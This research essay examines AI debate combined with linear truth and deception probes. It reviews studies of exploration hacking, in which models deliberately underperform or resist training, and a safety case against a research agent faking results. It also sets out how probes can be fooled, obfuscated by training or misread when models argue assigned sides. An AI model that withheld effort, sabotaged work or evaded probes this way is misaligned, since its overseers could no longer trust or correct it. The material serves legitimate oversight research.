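The training algorithm can use the reading without showing it to the judge, by subtracting a penalty from a debater's reward whenever the probe flags that debater. Suppose Alice's reward is her share of the judge's votes, minus 0.5 if the probe flags her opening answer. With the same error rates as before, the penalty averages 0.45 when she argues against her belief and 0.025 when she argues for it. Arguing against her belief then increases her average reward only if it raises her share of the votes by more than 42.5 percentage points.

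False alarms do less damage here than in a single verdict. About half the penalties would fall on sincere debaters, but training averages over many debates, and insincere debaters are penalized at a far higher rate. With the penalty, the game is no longer zero-sum unless Bob receives the points that Alice loses. If he does, he also gains points from false alarms about her.

Researchers also have to decide which debater's activations to use. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer when they use the trained model. Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can, whether or not he believes it is wrong, and they accept that he may lie. Penalising Alice's opening answer there would target what users receive. Penalising Bob as well might make him more honest, but could also discourage him from raising an objection that he thinks is probably wrong but that turns out to be right.

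A penalty can discourage deception from the start of training, before a model becomes skilled at it. Hubinger saw this advantage in training on oversight signals generally, but warned that such training might produce "obfuscated models", which pass the check only because training optimised them to pass. In the example above, if Alice found a way of lying that the probe caught only 10% of the time, the extra penalty she could expect for insincerity would fall from 42.5 points to 2.5.

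### The reading is kept for an audit

Researchers can avoid rewarding that discovery by leaving the probe out of training and applying it to the finished model. Hubinger credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with comparing such a check to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. If the model fails, its developers discard it and start again. A low probe score is then stronger evidence of honesty than it would be if training had rewarded low scores.

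Researchers running an audit can also make better use of an imperfect probe than a judge can, because they only need to estimate the overall rate of insincerity, not decide whether each debater is insincere. If nobody argued against their belief, the probe would still flag 5% of the debaters. In the example it flags 9.25%, before rounding. Dividing the extra 4.25 points by the 85-point difference between the flagging rates for insincere and sincere debaters gives the correct rate of insincerity, 5%. This calculation requires accurate error rates. If the probe's false-alarm rate were really 9.25% in debates, every flag could be false, and the researchers would still conclude that 5% of the debaters were insincere.

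Choosing between finished models is a weak form of training, so it puts some pressure on the probe even when the probe is kept out of the reward. Suppose one deceptive model in ten passes the audit. A developer who audits up to ten deceptive models, discarding each one that fails, has a 65% chance of accepting one. A model could also have learned to hide its thinking before the audit. Hubinger doubted that transparency tools could withstand a model actively trying to fool them, so he considered building the checks into training despite the risk.

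An audit for lies also misses a debater that never makes its best argument. This problem is central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research, and ask how the company could show that the agent will not sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

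Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small in use, because debate training continues there.
4. The remaining errors are too few to do serious harm.

If the agent took 1,000 actions in a run and 1% were bad, that would be about 10 bad actions, which would be tolerable if effective sabotage required 50. Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to such low-stakes settings because it fails where one or two errors could be disastrous.

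They define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes. It needs information about the agent's internals mainly for the first step, because of exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids certain behaviour during training to influence how training changes it. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training used in debate, can strengthen only what the model tries. Suppose Bob writes eight critiques of the tree-building program. If one mentions n = 3, s = 3 and wins, training makes that objection more likely. If Bob leaves it out of all eight and they all lose, they receive the same reward. GRPO, a common algorithm, learns from the differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so it would learn nothing from the reward in this case.

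Bob might do this to protect a flaw that he wants to exploit later, such as one in the company's own software. Alice's wrong answer then survives because nobody challenges it, and the judge sees an ordinary debate. The theory of debate assumes optimal play, and that assumption no longer holds.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. This is a narrower target than showing that a model isn't scheming, because it needs no definition of scheming, only a reward and a way to estimate how much more of it the model could get. The guarantee is also useful only if the reward itself is sound. They don't know how to obtain one, and they call this "a major gap" in the argument. They suggest six starting points:

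- Train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much improvement should be possible.
- Use an explanation of the model's internal workings to predict whether training stopped improving because the debaters play well or because they failed to explore.
- Analyse the structure of the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
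- Build model organisms and test which methods force them to explore.
- Freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

The third and fourth suggestions involve looking inside the model, and Buhl and colleagues "strongly expect" that new techniques of this kind will be necessary. A debater that can't find a better argument and one that withholds it can write the same transcripts and show the same flat reward curve. They differ in what they are able to do, and more samples of their ordinary behaviour may never reveal that difference.

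A truth probe could supply part of the missing evidence. If Bob never mentioned the impossible input, but the probe classified "the program accepts n = 3, s = 3" as true from his activations, his silence would look deliberate. But someone would first have to think of that statement, which is hardest on the questions for which people need debate. The probe also couldn't rule out a better argument that Bob hasn't tried. Reading beliefs can therefore help expose exploration hacking, but it falls well short of an exploration guarantee.

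### Can a model really resist training?

Jang and colleagues showed that a model can resist reinforcement learning when researchers teach it how. They trained Qwen3-14B to write code with subtle errors whenever a task imported a software package common in safety evaluations. Its code passed about 65% of tests without this trigger and about 20% with it. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward correct code, but a strongly trained version kept failing when the trigger was present. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that had learned to give wrong answers recovered from 25% accuracy to over 50% under training, while one that had learned to pick the shortest answer did not improve.

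The deliberate failures were fairly easy to detect. Another model, reading only the code and a short justification, could reliably tell them from the failures of smaller, less capable models. Adding random noise to the trained weights also revealed the deception, because moderate noise made the model worse at ordinary tasks but temporarily better at the ones it was failing on purpose. When Jang and colleagues trained the biology model directly on good examples, its performance recovered within ten steps. They describe these results as "encouraging but expected", since the models had narrow training and reasoned openly about underperforming.

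Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied the question in debate in *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate*. They trained a critic, Llama-3.1-8B, to accept a liar's answers about health, using only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts. At first it caught 8% of the lies about health. With a judge that always penalised it for accepting such a lie, it caught about 74% by the end of training and was still improving, while a critic without the initial training had levelled off near 90%. The critic trained to accept lies fell further behind the other when the judge was weaker.

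In a second experiment, debaters trained against each other with instructions to answer badly on health questions. They improved more slowly on these than on other subjects, and longer debates slowed them further. This happened because learning no longer transferred between subjects, so progress elsewhere barely helped with health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. The result looked like successful exploration hacking, but the debaters were bad at it, and the judges penalised them for trying. When health questions made up half the training, the debaters improved equally fast on health and the other subjects. The gap also disappeared when the instruction was removed.

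In a companion post, Brown and colleagues conclude that bad behaviour can survive training even if the model has no successful strategy for preserving it. To remove the behaviour, training has to include situations that trigger it, the model has to sometimes act differently in them, the reward has to reflect the difference, the algorithm has to update on it, and the change has to generalise to other cases. An audit that looks only for a scheming debater would miss some of the ways this can fail, which supports Buhl and colleagues' decision to ask how much available reward the model fails to earn instead of what it intends.

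### Debate and probes together

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses probes to read debaters' activations during a debate and gives the result to an opponent, a judge or a training algorithm, or uses it to audit the trained debaters. So the error rates in the examples above can't yet be replaced with measured ones.

Brown and colleagues studied a critic that accepted false answers to questions it could answer correctly. A truth probe should reveal this kind of mismatch, but they tracked it through the critic's verdicts instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the nearest work on debaters' beliefs, measured what models believed about subjective questions before they chose a side to defend. An experiment that added a probe could check its readings during the debate against the beliefs measured beforehand.

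Good results for debate and for probes separately would not show how well they work together. A probe's accuracy outside debate may not carry over to debate, because the probe may not be detecting truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe trained only on cases where the true answer is also the prescribed one could be detecting either truth or what was prescribed.

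## When the rules tell a debater to argue against its belief

In many debate experiments, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so even a perfect truth probe will flag some debaters who are only following the rules. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one model, which represents the tree-building program as faulty. If the rules assign Alice the answer "correct", she has to argue against her belief, and the probe will flag her.

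Hubinger raised this objection to his own proposal for debaters that inspect each other. In his version, the first debater picks its answer, but the second is "forced to defend the second-most probable option" and has to make arguments it doesn't believe. A rule against deception would therefore forbid the game. Hubinger wanted a condition that would exclude a model that is deceiving its developers but permit the deception the game requires. His one candidate was per-episode myopia, meaning the model cares only about the debate it is in. A myopic debater might mislead the judge to win, but it would have no reason to behave well in training for the sake of some later goal. He thought myopia might be difficult to enforce. A truth probe can't test for it, because the probe doesn't measure a debater's aims.

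### What a flag means when the rules assign sides

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model represents one of them as true. If two copies of the model defend opposite answers, exactly one copy argues against its belief in each debate. A perfect probe flags that copy every time, so it flags half of all debaters whether the model is generally honest or dishonest.

The flag varies only in which copy gets it, and that depends on the model's own answer to the question. Researchers could learn the same thing by asking the model before the debate, as long as it answers honestly. If it doesn't, the probe is still useful, but as a way to find out the model's answer, not as a lie detector.

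Suppose the model's belief is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the judge always rules against the flagged debater.

| The model's belief is | Questions | The flagged debater defends | The judge's verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 800 | the wrong answer | right |
| wrong | 200 | the right answer | wrong |

The judge is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as the model. In the other 200 debates, the model is wrong and debate could have corrected it, but the flag counts against the debater defending the right answer, so the judge always picks the wrong answer.

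A judge who ignored the flags might do better or worse overall than the model alone. If the judge ruled correctly in 90% of the 800 debates and 60% of the 200, the total would be 720 + 120 = 840 correct rulings. If the 90% fell to 85%, the total would be 800, the same as the model alone. A careful judge could count the flag as evidence against the flagged debater. If the model is right 80% of the time, the flag puts the odds at 4 to 1 against that debater, and the judge should side with them only if the arguments favour them by more than 4 to 1.

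The flag also undermines the reason for assigning sides. Irving and colleagues assigned one honest debater and one liar in their experiment with digits, even though they believed the best equilibrium has two honest debaters. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training should find it. The reason is slightly different for consultancy, as a researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments explained in the comments on a 2024 post about it. A judge who knows that a model is 90% accurate can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it at all. When the rules assign the right and wrong answers equally often, deferring scores only 50%, so the judge must do something other than defer to score higher.

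If the judge could see a perfect probe's flags, the judge could again defer to the model's belief. In the example, accuracy would rise to 80% even if the judge never read the debate. Anyone who adds a probe to a debate with assigned sides should therefore compare the results with those of a judge who is simply given the model's direct answer. Otherwise, the experiment could seem to show that lie detection helps debate when the probe has only revealed the model's belief to the judge.

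Penalising flags in training would make even less sense under these rules. With the 0.5 penalty from the earlier example, each copy would lose 0.25 per debate on average, because half the time the rules assign it the answer it disbelieves. It can't choose another answer, so it could reduce the loss only by changing what the probe reads.

### Letting the debater choose

The 2018 rules avoid the problem because debaters choose their own answers, so "no one is forced to lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. Debaters can even admit ignorance if they can convince the judge that it is justified. If the probe flags a debater under these rules, that debater could have answered honestly but didn't.

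If both copies choose freely and defend what they believe, however, they will agree on all 1,000 questions, and neither will defend the right answer on the 200 where the model is wrong. Assigning sides guarantees that one of them does. A compromise is to let Alice choose, give Bob the opposite answer and probe only Alice's opening answer. If the probe flags that answer, Alice chose it despite disbelieving it, presumably because she expected it to win. When she is sincerely mistaken, Bob still defends the right answer.

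Rewards can assign a debater a side even when the instructions don't. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues describe the critic as having no assigned side. But one model plays both the solver and the critic, and the critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's share of the judge's votes. If the solution is right, the critic says so, and all eight votes go to the solver, then the critic's reward is zero. This may be why critics told to confirm correct solutions became as adversarial as the others. A flag on such a critic would often show only that the model still agrees with its own solution. The absence of a flag would be more interesting, because it would mean that the model represents its solution as wrong when reviewing it.

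In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) lets a single model, the consultant, choose which side to defend, and training rewards it for convincing a judge. Once the consultant is trained, the user takes its choice as the answer and no longer needs the judge. In regular consultancy, the rules assign the consultant's side at random, and the user follows the judge's verdict.

Suppose the best argument for the true answer convinces the judge 70% of the time and the best argument for the false one 60% of the time. In regular consultancy, the judge is right in 70% of the cases where the consultant defends the truth and 40% of the cases where it doesn't, an average of 55%. In open consultancy, a consultant that knows these figures always picks the true answer, because the judge is more likely to accept it.

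| Chance of convincing the judge (true answer / false answer) | Regular consultancy is right | Open consultancy is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% / 70% | 45% | 0% |

So open consultancy turns a small advantage for the truth into a perfect score and a small disadvantage into complete failure. Roger argues that this holds even for a scheming model, because training rewards it for picking the more convincing side. He also thinks open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. A debate's outcome depends on how one judge reacts to one pair of arguments, whereas a consultant that can't predict the judge's reaction does best by picking the side that is more convincing on average.

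A commenter who works on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on whether the judge also hears an opposing one. A judge who hears a single consultant might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to compare them. The commenter saw no reason to expect that removing the opponent would make it easier to convince the judge of the truth. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable models, but considered it an open question when and for which tasks the difference starts to matter.

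A probe would help most in the second row of the table, where the consultant represents one answer as true but defends the other because it is more persuasive. A perfect probe would flag it every time, and if the consultant's belief is right, reversing the flagged answers would raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. In the first row, the probe would never flag a consultant with correct beliefs. Under open rules, then, a flag shows the gap that debate training is supposed to close, between what a model believes and what it has found to be persuasive.

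Like a probe, open consultancy can't correct sincere mistakes. In the discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its errors.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of open rule in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant on nine tasks, with weaker models among the judges. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and an antagonist defends the other. To test this, they reused their existing debates, in which sides had been assigned. They asked the model each question directly and labelled as protagonist whichever debater had defended the model's direct answer. They selected the open consultancies in the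 same way.

If the model's direct answer reflects its belief, the protagonist in these debates therefore always argues for what the model believes and the antagonist always argues against it. A perfect probe would have flagged the antagonist in every debate. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions where the judge had the same information, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always ruled against the flagged debater would have had the same scores and caught none of the model's mistakes.

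The actual judges, who had only the arguments, caught some of the protagonist's wrong answers. When the protagonist was wrong, judges were right much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When it was right, they did somewhat worse in debate, because a capable opponent talked some of them out of the correct answer. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the questions about hidden texts. On the other two kinds of question, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Debate helped only when the protagonist was wrong, but those cases matter most when researchers use the verdicts for training.

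Judges were also worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the rules had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder. The same pattern could also appear if a model argues better for what it believes. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations, because a debater with the true answer usually believes it too.

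### Do models choose the side they believe?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured belief separately from truth by using questions with no agreed answer. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

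To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times and took the most common answer. They then asked paraphrased versions and dropped any question on which at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145. The models answered these very consistently, with average scores between 0.01 and 0.02 on a measure of variability that runs from 0 to about 1.1. This is close to the idea of a default belief, but the researchers used only the models' answers and didn't read their activations, so the study can't show whether a probe would have given the same results.

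Next, each model chose which side to defend, knowing its goal was to convince the judge. The prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The difference was highly significant in both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where there was no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

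When a debater knows something about the judge, its choice of side is therefore poor evidence of what it believes. A flag would be informative here, since the model had a free choice and defended what it didn't believe. But the flag wouldn't show bad intent, because the prompt told the models to win and choosing the judge's side is a reasonable way to do that.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with instructions to be objective instead of playing the character. Each pair of models argued both sides of all 145 questions. Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was rated 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. When they took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing.

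Carro and colleagues then rated each model as two players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their belief. Weak debating skill doesn't fully explain the gap. In the debates with turns, the gap was fairly small for both o3, the strongest model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker ones, and especially large for GPT-4o. Consultants also won more often when they agreed with their side, whether or not they had chosen it.

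Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge's opinions could also explain it. In the simultaneous debates, about 85% of the verdicts on a given question went to the same answer, whichever model was defending it. Many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have, also have an answer that most people and models would accept. A debater who argues against lying here probably believes what it says, agrees with the judge, and has the easier case. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this advantage for the side a model believes. A better test would use questions on which the models disagree, and compare how often the same answer wins when its defender believes it and when its defender disbelieves it.

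Argument quality showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief on the same question, without being told which were which. It more often chose the arguments against belief as better in relevance, clarity and use of evidence. Those arguments also contained somewhat more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the analogy applies to AI. An answer that few people would accept may simply need more careful support.

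If the quality of an argument and its persuasiveness really do differ like this, a judge without opinions of its own could be in a worse position than Claude 3.5 Haiku was. Such a judge would have little to go on except the arguments, and the debater arguing against its belief might have the better-looking case.

The judge in this study was a model, which Carro and colleagues list as a limitation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people instead. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found little sign that true answers were easier to argue for, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. When people never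 learned whether they had been right, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%. Most of these conversations had no opponent, and the experiments varied whether the assigned answer was true, not whether the model believed it, so they don't contradict Carro and colleagues directly. They suggest that a persuasive advantage found with one model judge may not hold for people.

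### Flagging single claims

A debater can defend an assigned answer without lying about the facts. Lawyers, for example, may argue for a client they think is guilty, but they may not tell the court something they know to be false. Everyone in the courtroom understands that a lawyer's role determines which side they argue. A debate judge who knows that the rules assign sides can likewise treat the debater's answer as assigned, and apply the probe only to the specific claims the debater makes to support it.

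Suppose the rules make Alice defend the tree-building program. Her true statements about the sample inputs won't produce a flag, but when Bob brings up n = 3, s = 3, she has to deny that the smallest possible total is 5, deny that the program accepts the input, or change the subject. Either denial produces a flag if she knows it is false, and the judge can notice a change of subject without one. A flag now shows the judge which statement to check, and it is a false statement that Alice could have avoided.

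Probing individual claims can also reveal a mistake in the model's overall belief, because a model may represent the parts of a question more accurately than the whole. For example, a model might represent the program as correct after a quick look, yet represent both "the smallest total for three nodes is 5" and "the program accepts n = 3, s = 3" as true. A probe applied to the debaters' positions would flag Bob, who is right, while one applied to their claims would pass both of his statements and flag Alice if she denied either one.

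If the model is wrong about one of the parts, the probe flags the wrong debater again. For example, if the model believes that the smallest total is 3, the probe would flag Bob's claim that the total is 5. The judge can correct this by adding 3 + 1 + 1, which is much easier than deciding whether the whole program is correct.

For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. A probe that could read degrees of belief might compare a debater's stated confidence with its actual confidence. A debater assigned to a side could then honestly say that a point in its favour has a 20% chance of being true, though it would probably lose the debate.

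The rules must allow this kind of honesty. Carro and colleagues required the opposite in their 2026 study with human judges. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they made each one argue from a general view that fitted its assigned statement. For example, a debater defending a false statement about US policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed. This kept the two sides distinct, but when a well-informed debater defended a false statement, a perfect probe would flag its central claims as well as its answer. The flags would again show only which side it had been assigned.

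Flagging claims also requires more of the probe. While the model argues for a side, the probe's output must track whether the model believes each statement, not whether the statement helps that side.

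## What a probe reads in a model that argues a side

A probe measures whatever distinguished the examples used to fit it. In most published work, those examples are short replies to factual questions, which the model gives either honestly or under an instruction to lie. A debater's speech, by contrast, mixes true and false claims in support of one answer, and the model writes it because the rules or the reward call for it.

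### From activations to a score

Let h be the list of activations for one token (a small piece of text) at a given layer. A linear probe with weights w and a constant b gives it the score

σ(w·h + b),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activations and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take a toy layer with three activations, h = (0.8, 0.2, −0.4), and a truth probe with w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score is about 0.62, slightly on the "true" side.

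Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression. They run the model on statements with known labels (y = 1 for true, y = 0 for false), record the activations, and let a computer search for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] + λ‖w‖²,

where s is the probe's score for each statement. The sum grows when a true statement gets a low score or a false one a high score. The last term keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise fit accidents in the data. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If all the true statements happened to be longer, the probe might end up measuring length.

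Researchers also choose which activations to use. The truth of a statement may depend on its last word, so truth probes usually read the final token or the marker that ends the model's reply. Deception probes often average over the whole reply. Another method adds a question such as "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at the model's answer. Middle layers tend to work best, but performance can depend heavily on the layer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fitted a truth probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

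### How much the fitting prompts decide

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues report some of the most encouraging results for deception probes. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied a true fact as if the model had written it. They cut the last five tokens, so the probe read the activations for a fragment such as "The blue whale is the...", which is not yet true or false. Since the words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

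This probe transferred to quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that sets the cut-off score, and after they corrected it the detection rate was 73.2%.

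In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one of these, which pressures models to misstate facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. They then fitted 2,000 probes, varying four choices. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

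Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the difficult dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. With the best instructions for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked those instructions after seeing the test results. The best single pair they chose in advance averaged 0.721. They suggest matching a probe to the kind of deception its users fear most.

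For debate, the more useful comparison may be with probes fitted on one part of a dataset and tested on the rest, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A probe fitted on debates might do similarly well on further debates. But such a score wouldn't show what the probe had learned, and debates contain an obvious wrong signal that it could learn.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

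When an assistant answers honestly, the true answer is also the one it is supposed to give, so a probe fitted on its replies could be measuring either. In a debate, the two can differ. If the rules require Alice to defend the tree-building program, which she internally represents as faulty, the true answer is "incorrect" but she is supposed to answer "correct".

Dylan Jayabahu isolates this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with one letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter.

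| The user is | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| an ally | 1 | 1 |
| an ally | 0 | 0 |
| a rival | 1 | 0 |
| a rival | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher fits one probe to the secret bit and another to the prescribed answer using only ally trials, the two probes will be identical because they are trained on the same activations and labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally data cannot show which of the two properties the probe measures.

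On rival trials the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Let A(truth) be the probe's AUROC for the secret bit, which is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 gets a higher score than a random trial with bit 0, counting a tie as half. Let A(prescribed) be its AUROC for the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so A(prescribed) is the chance that a random trial with bit 0 scores higher than a random trial with bit 1. In any such pair, either one trial scores higher or they tie, so

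A(truth) + A(prescribed) = 1.

For example, if two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.1 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9, the bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs, so A(truth) is 0.25 and A(prescribed) is 0.75. The identity follows from the labels alone, whatever the probe has learned. A truth AUROC near 0 is therefore also a nearly perfect AUROC for the prescribed answer, though it might look like evidence that the model has hidden or erased the truth.

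Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals until it did so in every test. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs, which means it ranked them almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the bit.

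Probes fitted on honest answers don't always reverse. These probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Whether a probe reverses can also depend on which honest answers the researcher used to fit it. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two ally-fitted probes, one fitted under the prompt in use and one under a different prompt. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Researchers can therefore infer very little from a perfect score on honest answers about how a probe will behave when the model argues against what it represents as true.

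Instruction pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't avoid the problem. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that said nothing about the bit, and probes could still detect whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. In a debate, a probe like that might detect only that the debater had been assigned a side.

### How far the game resembles a debate

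The game has single-letter answers, and its prompt states the truth, so a probe that scores 1.000 may only be reading a copy of that statement. Jayabahu partly addressed this with prompts in which the model had to work out the bit, such as by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive but not trained to, a probe fitted on ally and rival trials was at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 at deeper layers. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But three attempts at reinforcement learning failed to produce a model that selectively deceived rivals about a bit it had to infer. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on stated bits to inferred ones without refitting it, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

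The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 also changes two things at once, since the better probe was trained on rival trials and on about twice as many examples. Even when a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, that information need not influence the answer. When Jayabahu added the direction found by the better probe to the activations of the Gemma model trained to deceive, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

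The solution requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught lying. Debate makes such examples easier to get because researchers can assign the sides. They can take programs they know to be right or wrong, have the model argue both sides of each, and label the activations with the correct answer. The probe's training data would then include cases where the correct answer differs from the assigned side, but none where a debater chose to deceive. The probe would also still have to transfer to questions that people can't label.

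Researchers would also need to report a probe's results separately for debaters arguing with and against their belief. If a probe perfectly tracked the answer each debater was supposed to defend, and the debaters' beliefs were right, its AUROC for detecting the true answer would be 1 on debaters arguing for what they believe and 0 on the others. With equal numbers of each, its overall AUROC would be 0.5, the same as if it had detected nothing.

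### Conspiracy theorists and medieval physicians

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied the problem with full sentences. They told three models to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. There were 15 personas with roughly 100 yes-or-no questions each. Every model answered each question once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. The prompts described the characters but didn't tell the models what to answer.

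To establish the model's default belief, the researchers sampled five answers to each question from the model acting as a helpful assistant. They kept only questions on which the assistant agreed with the facts, so any false answer the model later gave in character contradicted its default belief. They count such an answer as a lie even if it fits the persona's beliefs, because it can harm a user just as much.

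von Klinski and colleagues then tested eight earlier probes, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat. Most did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every true answer then came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, which made the prompt useless as a clue. They also tested whether the probes confused truth with three other properties:

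- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so that the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 then appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11], so the wrong answer is the one that follows the instruction.

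Here are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Examples used to fit the probe | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
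| The new probe's examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The compliance test results are the most worrying for debate. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, which means they ranked answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct ones. The exception scored 0.000 on the persona-belief test. If the rules tell Alice to defend the program, every sentence that supports it follows the instruction, and such a probe could rate her false claims as true because they help her side.

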